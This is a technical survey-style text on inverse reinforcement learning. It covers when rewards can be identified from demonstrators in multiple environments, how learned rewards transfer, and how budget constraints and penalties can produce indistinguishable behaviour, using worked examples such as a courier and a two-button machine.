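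The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the right-hand side cannot either. Under the rank condition, γw − γ̃w̃ is then a constant, and w − w̃ equals the same constant. Because γ and γ̃ differ, w and w̃ must both be constant. The condition does not restrict the size of the two discount factors, so in principle any difference between them is enough.

Rolland and colleagues checked these conditions in several environments. In 100 randomly generated pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the highest possible. They also used a grid of 100 squares in which the agent moves to a random neighboring square with probability α and otherwise moves as intended. Demonstrators with α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 were enough to fix the reward, and so were demonstrators with the same α and different discount factors.

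Real environments often have an exogenous part of the state, meaning one that evolves independently of the actions and of everything else. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then never identifiable, however many demonstrators the observer watches. For a courier, the weather is exogenous. If we subtract 5 from every reward on rainy days, the courier's expected total falls by the same amount whatever the courier does. This wouldn't change the courier's behavior in a dry town or a wet one, so watching both can't reveal how much the courier dislikes rain.

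### Transfer without full identification

The courier's feelings about rain don't matter if we only want to predict routes in a third town, since the courier can't control the rain there either. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two environments leads to the right behavior in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator in the third would not have narrowed the set of rewards further. Equivalently, adding the third environment must increase the rank by exactly n.

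Rolland and colleagues tested this condition on a windy grid with 400 states, each a combination of a square and a wind direction. The wind blows the agent an extra step. Because the wind is exogenous, no number of demonstrators fixes the reward. Adding demonstrators under different wind distributions narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four demonstrators, after which adding more made no difference. A reward learned from four demonstrators produced the right policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

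Their other example is a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and an exogenous productivity level, each with 20 possible values. From two environments with productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, they obtained a matrix of rank 552, but identification requires 799. Part of this shortfall arises because capital evolves by the same law in both environments, so shaping based on any function of capital alone adds the same term in both and cannot be detected. The condition for transfer still held for a third environment with a volatility of 0.6, 15 times the higher of the two observed values.

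Seeing demonstrators with two discount factors is not always enough to predict behavior under a third in the same environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that it is enough when some action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent's chance of ending up in each state is the same whether it takes that action before or after any other. They also give a counterexample with three states and two actions, in which the choice of action moves probability between states 1 and 2 but never changes the chance of reaching state 3. The demonstrators therefore never trade off state 3 against the other states, but its unknown reward can still affect the choice between states 1 and 2 when the discount factor changes.

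### Demonstrators with a deadline

A single environment can replace several if the demonstrator has a deadline. Suppose the two-button machine stops after two presses and nothing that happens afterwards matters. On the last press, the place agent has no reason to favor either button, so it presses each half the time, while the button agent presses "go to B" 62 percent of the time. The observer can therefore infer g from the last press, just as they could from a disconnected machine. On the first press, both agents choose "go to B" 62 percent of the time, and the observer can use g to solve for x.

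The general result needs a reward that does not change over time. If the reward could change at every step, the observer could choose a new value function for every step, and the reward would again be ambiguous. Kim and colleagues analyzed the constant case for environments without randomness and with no reward after the deadline. Cao and colleagues extended their result to environments with randomness and to any known reward after the deadline.

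Their Theorem 3 gives a necessary condition called full access. The demonstrator must be able to reach every state from the starting state in the same number of steps. Otherwise, it may never visit some states, or may have to alternate between groups of states. If it alternates between two groups, adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other does not affect its choices, because the demonstrator cannot alter the schedule of these changes.

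Theorem 4 adds a condition called full action rank. Each sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted time the demonstrator spends in each state before the deadline. Full action rank means that there are n sequences whose lists are linearly independent. Under full access, the policies at every step fix the reward up to a constant if and only if full action rank holds.

In an environment without randomness, these conditions are often easy to meet. If the demonstrator can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough. The two-button machine has d = 1, which gives the two presses above. Cao and colleagues give another example, in which state A leads to B or C, B leads back to A, and C leads to B. The demonstrator has a choice only in A, but a deadline of 7 steps is enough.

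A demonstrator with a deadline has a different policy for each number of steps remaining, so the observer needs many short records that all include the deadline. The observer must also know what the demonstrator expects to gain or lose when time runs out.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer with one environment and no deadline can still fix the reward by assuming that it does not depend on the action. The log-odds between two actions in a state then reflect only the future:

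β log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = γ ( E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,a′] )

The observer can solve these equations for V, up to a constant, exactly when constants are the only functions whose expected next value is the same for every action. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the same rank condition as for two discount factors. In both cases the observer has removed the immediate reward from the comparison between actions, by assumption here and by measurement with two discount factors.

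Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had given a similar result for environments without randomness, under a condition on how states are linked. Two states are linked if both can directly follow the same state, or if both are linked to a third state. Cao and colleagues prove that in such environments the observer can recover a state-only reward if and only if all the states are linked, provided that the demonstrator's choices determine which linked state comes next. They found that Fu, Luo and Levine had not stated the role of actions precisely. If a demonstrator has only one action and that action can lead anywhere, all the states are linked, but the observer learns nothing about the reward from the demonstrator's behavior.

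Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied state-only rewards for perfect demonstrators. An observer who chooses a series of environments can recover the reward up to a constant and a scale factor. The scale stays unknown because doubling every reward does not change which behavior is optimal. Doubling the reward does make an entropy-regularized demonstrator's mistakes rarer, so an observer who knows the temperature can determine the scale.

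The state-only assumption can fit the data and still be wrong. On the original two-button machine, it forces g = 0 and so x = 1, which is the place agent's reward but not the button agent's. The anchor assumption in the previous section gave the correct reward only for the button agent. Some behavior would contradict the state-only assumption. For example, an agent that pressed "go to B" 62 percent of the time in A and 50 percent in B could not have a state-only reward on this machine, because the buttons lead to the same destinations in both states.

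A less drastic way to narrow the class is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which works only if the list of features is right. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was some combination of sales, remaining capital and investment. This leaves 803 unknowns: 400 state values in each of the two environments and three weights. The corresponding matrix had rank 803, so the same two environments that had left the unrestricted reward far from determined now fixed it completely, including the constant, because no combination of these three features is the same in every state.

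### Environments that barely differ

The rank conditions either hold or don't, and they assume that the observer knows both policies exactly. With real data, the two environments also need to differ enough. Cao and colleagues note that how stable the solution is depends on whether the linear system is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the measured policies cause only small errors in the values.

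*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which this goes badly wrong. It has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The demonstrator earns 1 for each step in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount ε.

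For any ε above zero, the rank condition holds, and knowing the policies exactly would fix the reward. But at ε = 0.01, the demonstrator takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8 percent of the time, and a demonstrator with the opposite reward would take it about 50.2 percent of the time. An observer with limited data could easily infer the opposite reward.

Suppose the observer then uses that reward in a new environment, where state 1 is permanent and an agent in state 0 can choose to stay or to move to state 1. An agent with the true reward would stay in state 0 about 21 percent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward about 96 percent of the time. Measured by the true reward, the loss is about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2. (The transition law printed in the paper for this last environment has the states the other way round and would give a loss of only about 1.1. The reported 4.81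 matches the version described here.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring the difference between environments by principal angles. The shaping terms of an environment form a subspace of the space of rewards, and principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. All environments share the constant direction, so the smallest angle is always zero. The reward is identifiable if the next smallest angle is above zero, and the larger that angle is, the more error the observer can tolerate.

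For the two-button machine, we can calculate this angle and compare it with the amount of data needed. The last column below shows about how many presses an observer who pools both states needs in each environment for the evidence separating the place agent from the button agent to reach two standard errors.

| Second environment | Angle | Change in the place agent's log-odds | Presses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
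| Buttons swapped | 53° | 1 | 34 |
| γ raised from 0.5 to 0.9 | 15° | 0.4 | 230 |
| γ raised from 0.5 to 0.51 | 0.5° | 0.01 | 340,000 |

All three pairs satisfy the rank condition, but the last would be useless in practice.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if two demonstrators act in sufficiently different environments, and a learned reward makes both of them close enough to optimal, the reward will lead to nearly optimal behavior under any transition law. For a single demonstrator, their guarantee covers only small changes to the transition law. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward with high probability, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of demonstrators and the inverse square of the permitted error. It assumes that the observer can already find a good policy for a given reward. Gridworld experiments supported the theory.

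Even tiny errors in the transition probabilities can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues guard against this with a test based on singular values, which measure how strongly the equations respond to changes in the unknowns. Suppose that each estimated transition matrix is within a distance e of the true one. If the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds e√(2k) times the larger discount factor, then the true environments satisfy the rank condition. The test uses the second smallest singular value because the smallest is always zero for the true matrix.

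### Choosing environments and carrying the reward over

If environments differ so much in what they reveal about the reward, an observer who can choose among them should choose carefully. A robotics laboratory, for example, can cheaply change an object's weight but has to pay a skilled operator for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing environments and a guarantee on how much data the method needs.

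The method first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how sensitive the demonstrator's behavior in each environment would be to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It then requests the next demonstrations in the environment where this sensitivity is greatest. Directions that correspond to an environment's own shaping terms add nothing to its sensitivity, because behavior there does not respond to them.

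After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In unfamiliar environments, an extra error can remain however much data is collected, because the available environments may not reveal every part of the reward that matters there. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the temperature is known, though a wrong temperature only adds an error proportional to how suboptimal it makes the demonstrator appear.

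Often the observer has demonstrations from only one environment, plus transition data from the new one. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fix the reward with an anchor assumption, as economists do, and ask how errors in estimating it affect decisions in the new environment. If one estimates the reward first and then treats it as known in the new environment, any failure to fit the first environment's equations becomes an error in the reward for the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve both sets of equations together, and prove that this removes the leading effect of such failures. Errors from limited transition data in either environment remain.

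They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, using no treatment as the anchor. With 2,500 demonstrations from the original environment and 25,000 episodes from an altered one, solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss of the resulting treatment policy barely changed, falling from 0.171 to 0.168. The improvement would therefore help a doctor much more in predicting how well a patient is likely to do than in choosing a treatment.

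Both procedures estimate the reward that the anchor singles out, so neither can correct a wrong anchor.

### What the observer has to assume

Every result for multiple environments depends on the reward being the same in all of them. Two couriers in two towns may want different things, and even a single courier may appear to if a budget unknown to the observer limits choices in only one town. In such cases the linear equations sometimes have no solution, and the observer can tell that something is wrong. But rewards that differ between environments can also produce policies that fit some other shared reward perfectly.

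The observer must also know the transition probabilities and discount factors. The observer can estimate the transition probabilities from data, but can't directly see the discount factor, which describes the demonstrator's patience. Rawat and Rust note that economists often treat it as known in advance. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who showed that demonstrators with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. Not knowing the temperature is less of a problem if it is the same in every environment, because the observer can still recover the reward up to a constant and a scale.

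The demonstrators must also have adapted to each environment. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. Suppose nobody tells the place agent about the swapped wires. It keeps pressing "go to B" 62 percent of the time, believing this takes it to B. An observer who thinks the agent knows about the swap will solve the equations, find that g = 0.5 and x = 0, and conclude that the agent is the button agent. The equations have an exact solution, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from the data. Drivers in a town with a new one-way system, or car buyers in the first months of a new tax, may be in the same position, so an observer would need to wait until they had learned how the new environment works.

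## When a constraint and a penalty produce the same behavior

A courier with a limit can behave exactly like one with different preferences and no limit. For an entropy-regularized demonstrator, this happens with almost every budget constraint. An observer can in principle tell a hard constraint from a severe penalty, but may need a very long record of behavior to do so.

### A limit on the shortcut

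At the courier's junction, the main road is worth 0 and the shortcut past the school is worth 2. With β = 1 and no limit, the courier takes the shortcut on 88 percent of mornings. Suppose the employer allows it on at most 75 percent of mornings on average. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) works through this case with the same numbers.

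The courier picks the probability p of taking the shortcut to maximize 2p + H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the choice. The slope of this expression is 2 − log(p/(1−p)), which stays positive until p reaches 0.88. The courier therefore raises p to its limit of 0.75.

At that point the slope is 2 − log 3 ≈ 0.90, which is the multiplier ξ. If the employer dropped the limit and charged 0.90 for each trip past the school, the shortcut would be worth log 3 ≈ 1.10, and the courier would choose it on 75 percent of mornings. The multiplier is also the rate at which the courier gains as the limit loosens, so raising the limit to 76 percent would be worth about 0.009 per morning (0.90 × 0.01).

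| Value of the shortcut | Limit | Multiplier | Mornings on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | none | – | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.90 | 75% |
| 10 | 75% | 8.90 | 75% |
| 1 | none | – | 73% |
| 1 | 75% | 0 | 73% |

If free to choose, a courier who values the shortcut at 10 would skip it about once in 22,000 mornings. Under the limit, this courier behaves just like one who values it at 2, and any value of at least 1.10 would fit the record equally well. The couriers would start to differ if the employer lifted the limit. A courier who values the shortcut at 1 takes it on 73 percent of mornings with or without the limit, so an inactive limit leaves no trace at all. (If the temperature were unknown too, 75 percent would also fit a more careless courier with no limit, a value of 2 and β = 1.82.)

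### From one junction to a whole environment

At a single junction, the employer limits a probability that the courier chooses directly. In a longer problem, the expected cost can be a nonlinear function of the probabilities the courier chooses. Suppose the courier passes the school only after turning left at two junctions in a row. The probability of passing the school is 1 if the courier always turns left and 0 if the courier never does. If the courier turns left half the time at each junction, the probability is 1/4, whereas a linear function would give 1/2.

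A constraint and a penalty may not produce the same behavior when the problem is not convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a simple example. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below 1/2. The solution is 30 degrees. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimizing cos x + k sin x instead. For any k below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which violates the constraint. For any k above 1, it is at 0 degrees, which is stricter than necessary. At k = 1 these two extremes tie, so no penalty coefficient gives 30 degrees.

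A change of variables avoids this problem for Markov decision processes. Instead of the policy, take the occupancy measure as the unknown:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

These shares add to 1. The expected discounted total of any reward or cost is its average under μ, divided by 1 − γ. A set of non-negative shares is a valid occupancy measure exactly when the flow into each state matches the flow out:

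Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) ν(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) μ(s′,a′)

Here ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The equations are linear, so the average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. Dividing μ(s,a) by the total share of state s recovers the policy. In the school example, averaging the occupancy measures of "always left" and "never left" gives a policy that turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second. This policy leads past the school with probability 1/2, the average of the two original policies' probabilities.

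The demonstrator's problem is now to maximize

Σ μ(s,a) ( r(s,a) + β H(π(·|s)) )

subject to Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ) b. The reward and the cost are both linear in μ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the entropy bonus is strictly concave, which means that a mixture of two different occupancy measures earns a larger bonus than the average of the two. The reason is that the mixture blends their action probabilities at each state, and blending different probabilities raises entropy. Two different occupancy measures in one environment must come from policies that differ at some state both visit, since otherwise they would never diverge.

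### Turning a budget into a price

The Lagrangian replaces the budget with a price ξ on any cost above it:

L(μ, ξ) = Σ μ(s,a) ( r(s,a) + β H(π(·|s)) ) − ξ ( Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a) − (1 − γ) b )

Once ξ is fixed, the term with b is constant, and the rest is the objective of an unconstrained demonstrator with reward r − ξc. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state in Proposition 3.4 that if some policy stays strictly under the budget, then for some ξ ≥ 0 this unconstrained demonstrator has exactly the same policy as the constrained one. The result holds for any strictly convex regularization, such as the standard entropy bonus.

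To picture the proof, suppose we plot each occupancy measure as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward plus entropy bonus on the vertical axis. A mixture of occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure and does at least as well as their average, so the upper edge of the plot is a concave curve. If the constraint is active, the constrained demonstrator sits on this curve directly above the budget. A line with some slope ξ touches the curve there, and every other point lies on or below it, so no policy does better when each unit of cost is penalized by ξ. Strict concavity rules out ties, because a mixture of two tied policies would beat both. If the highest point of the curve is already within the budget, ξ is zero.

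Slater's condition requires some policy to stay strictly under the budget. Without it, the budget could lie at the left-hand end of the curve, where the touching line may be vertical and the multiplier infinite. With it, we can bound the multiplier, as Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021) do in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*. For example, a courier who tosses a coin each morning is 0.25 under the budget and has an objective of 1.69, against 2.06 for the best permitted policy. This courier's point cannot be above the touching line, so the line's slope, which is the multiplier, is at most 0.37/0.25, or about 1.48. The true multiplier is 0.90.

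In a sequential problem, a constraint can exactly cancel an agent's reward. The place agent on the original two-button machine earns 1 for every step that it begins in B. If it starts in A with no budget, it presses "go to B" 62 percent of the time, and its expected discounted number of steps in B is 0.62. If a budget limits that number to 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so the constraint acts like a penalty of 1 per step in B, the same size as the reward. The agent then presses each button half the time in both states. An observer who did not know about the budget would conclude that the agent has no preferences.

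The multiplier that makes the penalty match the constraint depends on the reward, the transitions, the starting state and the budget, but is the same in every state. With several budgets, each has its own multiplier and the penalties add up. The multipliers need not be unique. For example, if two budgets limit the same trips to the same level, only the sum of their multipliers affects behavior.

An observer who overlooks a budget and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning will therefore recover r − ξc up to potential shaping, and will reproduce the behavior perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this works only if the observer considers a wide enough class of rewards. For example, an observer who assumes that the courier cares only about travel time and fuel may be unable to represent a penalty for passing a school.

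### Why the entropy bonus matters

Part of this equivalence holds without entropy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain and colleagues, 2019) proves that if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits, the penalized problem with the best penalty weights has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. The two problems may still produce different behavior.

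Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a penalty can fail to determine the behavior a constraint produces. Their example is an optimal agent with no entropy bonus and two actions, worth 0 and 1. The agent may take the action worth 1 at most 75 percent of the time, and it does so exactly 75 percent of the time. If a penalty on that action replaces the limit, the agent always takes it when the penalty is below 1 and never takes it when the penalty is above 1. When the penalty is exactly 1, both actions are worth 0, so every policy is optimal, including the 75 percent policy and those that break the limit.

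*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a less artificial case. An agent monitors two regions from a base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve this problem by tossing a fair coin at every step, which puts it in each place a third of the time.

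Now we can drop the requirements, give the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base, and choose a per-step reward for each region. If both region rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, so it can't spend a third in each region. If either is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the higher reward. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same total. So the constrained optimum is never the only optimum of the penalized problem.

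Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases are common because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained problem often does not. Where the constrained agent must randomize, the penalized problem must have ties between actions, and an entropy bonus of any size breaks them. If every place gives a reward of 1, an entropy-regularized agent can gain only from the bonus, so it tosses a fair coin at each step, which is exactly the constrained solution.

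The ties also affect algorithms that search for the penalty. One such algorithm sets a penalty, computes the agent's response, and raises the penalty if the agent exceeds the budget or lowers it if the agent is under. With the entropy bonus, the courier's response changes smoothly. If each adjustment is four times the excess, the penalty moves from 0 to 0.52, 0.78 and 0.87 as it approaches 0.90. Without the bonus, the courier switches between always and never taking the shortcut as the penalty crosses 2. In a problem with one state and two actions, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the policies from a standard method keep oscillating, while their entropy-regularized method settles on a policy that meets the constraint.

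An optimal demonstrator could even keep to a budget by adjusting such a penalty as it acts. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues design an agent that does this in the monitoring problem. It switches between policies that each break a requirement, but it meets all the requirements on average over time. We would see it stay in one region for long periods, then change policy. An entropy-regularized demonstrator with a fixed reward would not behave this way, because its choice probabilities depend only on the current state.

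The same test would identify a courier who keeps a tally. Suppose the courier interprets the 75 percent limit as at most three shortcuts in any four mornings. After three shortcuts in a row, this courier always takes the main road, while a courier penalized 0.90 per trip still takes the shortcut with probability 0.75. The equivalence between budgets and penalties therefore applies to limits on expected cost, not to limits that must hold over every stretch of days.

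### Rules with no exceptions

A budget on expected cost allows very costly outcomes as long as they are rare enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this a soft constraint in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and treat a hard constraint as the case where the budget equals the lowest possible cost. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, the demonstrator must avoid every outcome with a positive cost.

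We can see what happens to the price by tightening the courier's limit. With a limit of 1 percent the multiplier is 6.6, with 0.1 percent it is 8.9, and with 0.01 percent it is 11.2. It grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. At zero, no policy stays strictly under the budget, and no finite multiplier exists. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state Slater's condition as a requirement that the set of permitted occupancy measures have a relative interior. Every non-empty convex set has one, so their proposition needs the stronger condition used here.)

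With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty can make the demonstrator's true probability of an action exactly zero. Moving a small probability ε onto an action with a penalty of K lowers the expected reward by about εK, but raises the bonus by roughly βε log(1/ε). However large K is, the increase in the bonus exceeds the loss once ε is small enough.

An observer knows only that the action has not yet appeared in the record, not its true probability. The next table gives calculations from the choice formula rather than published results. It compares two actions that are equally good except for a penalty on one, at β = 1. The last column gives the number of visits to the state needed for the chance of never having seen the penalized action to fall to 5 percent.

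| Penalty | Probability of the action per visit | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 447 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 66,000 |

Each extra unit of penalty multiplies the required number of visits by about 2.7. At β = 2, an observer would need only 38 visits to test for a penalty of 5. A single sighting disproves a hard constraint, but visits without one can't confirm it. After 447 such visits, the observer has evidence only against penalties of about 5 or less, and a larger penalty would still fit the behavior.

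The demonstrator's other choices don't help much in telling a constraint from a penalty. In the earlier example of three equal routes, without discounting, closing route 2 would leave routes 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each, while a penalty of 10 on route 2 would leave them with 0.49999 each.

For optimal demonstrators, by contrast, a hard constraint and a severe penalty lead to the same behavior. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that any large enough finite penalty for failure makes every optimal controller safe. Even an infinitely long record of an optimal demonstrator avoiding an action is therefore no evidence for a constraint over a severe penalty. But a penalty cannot make choosing an action 75 percent of the time the only optimal behavior for such a demonstrator, as it can for an entropy-regularized one.

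### Zeros without a rule

If the observer somehow knew that an action had exactly zero probability, they could rule out a finite penalty, but they could not conclude that anyone had forbidden the action.

An action may be missing from demonstrations because it is impossible. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a general model of cars with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The driving record of a particular car on a particular road might never show speeds above 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or accelerations above 4 m/s², because of the car's engine. Scobee and Sastry count both limits as constraints, which is reasonable for predicting this car on this road. But a new engine would remove only the limit on acceleration, and a different road would remove only the limit on speed.

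The demonstrator may also not have considered the action. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. In one of the paper's simulations, a person considers only routes that end at a goal, and so overlooks a route that avoids a field of lava altogether. The robot assumes that the person rejected this route, and learns a badly wrong reward. An unnoticed option has the same effect on behavior as a forbidden one, and an observer who knows about neither will try to explain the behavior by the reward.

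Finally, a permitted action may lead unavoidably to a forbidden one. Suppose the town closes a street, and a one-way alley leads only into that street. The courier will never enter the alley, even though it is open. Scobee and Sastry account for this by removing any action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions, and repeating until no such actions remain. They note that the right treatment is less obvious when outcomes are random. If the alley led into the closed street only one time in a hundred, a courier who must never enter the street would still have to avoid the alley.

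Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. One rule requires a demonstrator to avoid a set of failure states, and another requires avoiding every state from which failure is inevitable. A policy that never fails cannot enter the larger set, since it would then fail, and a policy that avoids the larger set also avoids the failure states, because that set includes them. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, and a demonstrator with a given reward behaves the same under either. For a car that must not hit a tree, the larger set includes states in which the car is too close and too fast to stop or steer away. An observer cannot tell from safe driving whether the rule forbids only hitting the tree or also entering these states, so the unsafe set the observer learns may be larger than the true one.

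## Recovering the reward when the constraints are known

An observer who knows that the employer limits trips past the school won't mistake the limit for the courier's dislike of the street. But the observer still can't tell how much the courier values the shortcut, because a courier who values it at 2 and one who values it at 10 both take it on exactly 75 percent of mornings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) describe all the rewards that fit the behavior in such cases and prove when one of them will predict behavior under other conditions.

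### Pushing against a limit

The courier's share of shortcut mornings, p, can be at most 0.75. The shortcut's value pushes p up, and the entropy bonus pushes it toward 1/2. Their net effect is the slope calculated earlier, which at β = 1 is the shortcut's value minus log(p/(1−p)).

```
Shortcut worth 1     0 |-------------------o--| 0.75    net push 0
Shortcut worth 2     0 |---------------------o| 0.75    net push 0.90 to the right
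Shortcut worth 10    0 |---------------------o| 0.75    net push 8.90 to the right
```

The normal cone of the permitted set at a point is the set of net pushes that leave the bead at rest there. Between the ends of the wire, the cone contains only zero, because any other net push moves the bead. At the stop, it contains zero and every push to the right, because only a net push to the left can move the bead.

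For a whole environment, the bead's position becomes the occupancy measure, and the permitted set contains every occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations and the budgets. Potential shaping, positive or negative, doesn't change the demonstrator's occupancy measure, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. If a budget is active, rewarding its cost doesn't change the occupancy measure either, because the demonstrator has already used up the budget. Penalizing the cost has no effect until the penalty exceeds the budget's multiplier, beyond which the demonstrator stays under the budget.

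Theorem 4.5 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives the general condition. A reward fits the behavior exactly when subtracting the gradient of the regularizer from it leaves a push in the normal cone. The regularizer is the entropy bonus with a minus sign, and its gradient with respect to the occupancy measure is β log π(a|s). With the corollaries to the theorem (4.7 and 4.10), this gives the full set of rewards for an entropy-regularized demonstrator:

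r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] + Σᵢ ξᵢ cᵢ(s,a)

Here v is any function of the state, the sum runs over the active constraints, and each ξᵢ is any nonnegative number. Without the last term, this is the formula Cao and colleagues found for unconstrained demonstrators.

Every such reward fits, as the case of one active budget and any ξ shows. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, the observed policy is the best one for a demonstrator who has no budget but loses ξ in reward per unit of cost. It is still the best if we remove this penalty and impose the budget. Removing the penalty raises a policy's value by ξ times its cost, and no permitted policy gains more than the observed one, which already incurs the highest cost that the budget allows.

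The normal cone also describes demonstrators who never make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward itself must then lie in the cone, because there is no regularizer to subtract. Such demonstrators usually sit at a corner of the permitted set, where many different changes to the reward leave their behavior the same. The entropy bonus keeps the demonstrator away from corners of this kind by keeping every action probability above zero. Only shaping and active budgets can then make different rewards indistinguishable.

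At the courier's junction, the formula gives a gap of log 3 + ξ between the two roads, so the gap can take any value from about 1.10 upwards, as found earlier.

Sometimes the observer learns almost nothing about the reward. Suppose the place agent on the two-button machine starts in A and may spend at most 0.5 expected discounted steps in B. As calculated earlier, it presses each button half the time. An observer who knows the budget can rule out an agent whose only preference is to avoid B, because that agent would have stayed under the budget. But the behavior fits an agent with no preferences, which would happen to spend exactly 0.5 expected discounted steps in B, and an agent that earns 1,000 for every step in B equally well.

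With n states, one environment leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, and an active budget adds one more, which can't be negative. This extra freedom isn't a form of shaping. If a cost were a shaping term, every policy would have the same expected cost, so no policy could stay strictly under an active budget, as Slater's condition requires.

### Which errors survive a change of environment

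By Theorem 4.12, the learned reward leads to the right behavior for all budgets and all transition laws close to the original if and only if it equals the true reward plus a constant.

Adding a constant to the reward never affects behavior, so only the converse needs a proof, which takes two steps. First, suppose every budget is loose enough that no constraint is active. If the learned and true rewards still produce the same policy in the original environment, they can differ only by shaping with some potential η. Loosening the budgets therefore reveals any extra multiple of a cost, such as the difference between valuing the shortcut at 2 and at 10.

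Suppose the environment then changes slightly, so that one action in one state leads to state y instead of state x with a small extra probability δ. The difference between the learned and true rewards still contains the old probabilities, so it differs from a proper shaping term for the new environment by γδ(η(y) − η(x)), but only for that action in that state. An agent with the learned reward therefore behaves like one with the true reward plus a bonus or penalty on that action there. Any such bonus or penalty changes how often the demonstrator takes the action, so the policies match only if η(x) = η(y). Since y could be any state, η must be constant.

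Such an error can be small, as in the two-button machine. Suppose that pressing "go to B" in A now fails one time in ten and leaves the machine in A. The button agent still presses it 62.2 percent of the time there, while the place agent's rate falls to 61.4 percent. An observer who had confused the two agents would mispredict the rate by less than one percentage point. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) bound the loss from errors like this. If the observer knows the original behavior perfectly and the possible rewards are bounded, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the two environments.

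An observer who allows any reward can never meet the condition for exact transfer with one environment, because shaping always leaves n − 1 numbers undetermined besides the constant (Corollary 4.13). This is true even when the constraints are known. *Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an EPFL thesis, contains a practical example of failed transfer. One of its two algorithms, adapted from the imitation method IQ-Learn, found a reward for which the demonstrator was optimal, but the reward failed when the transition probabilities changed.

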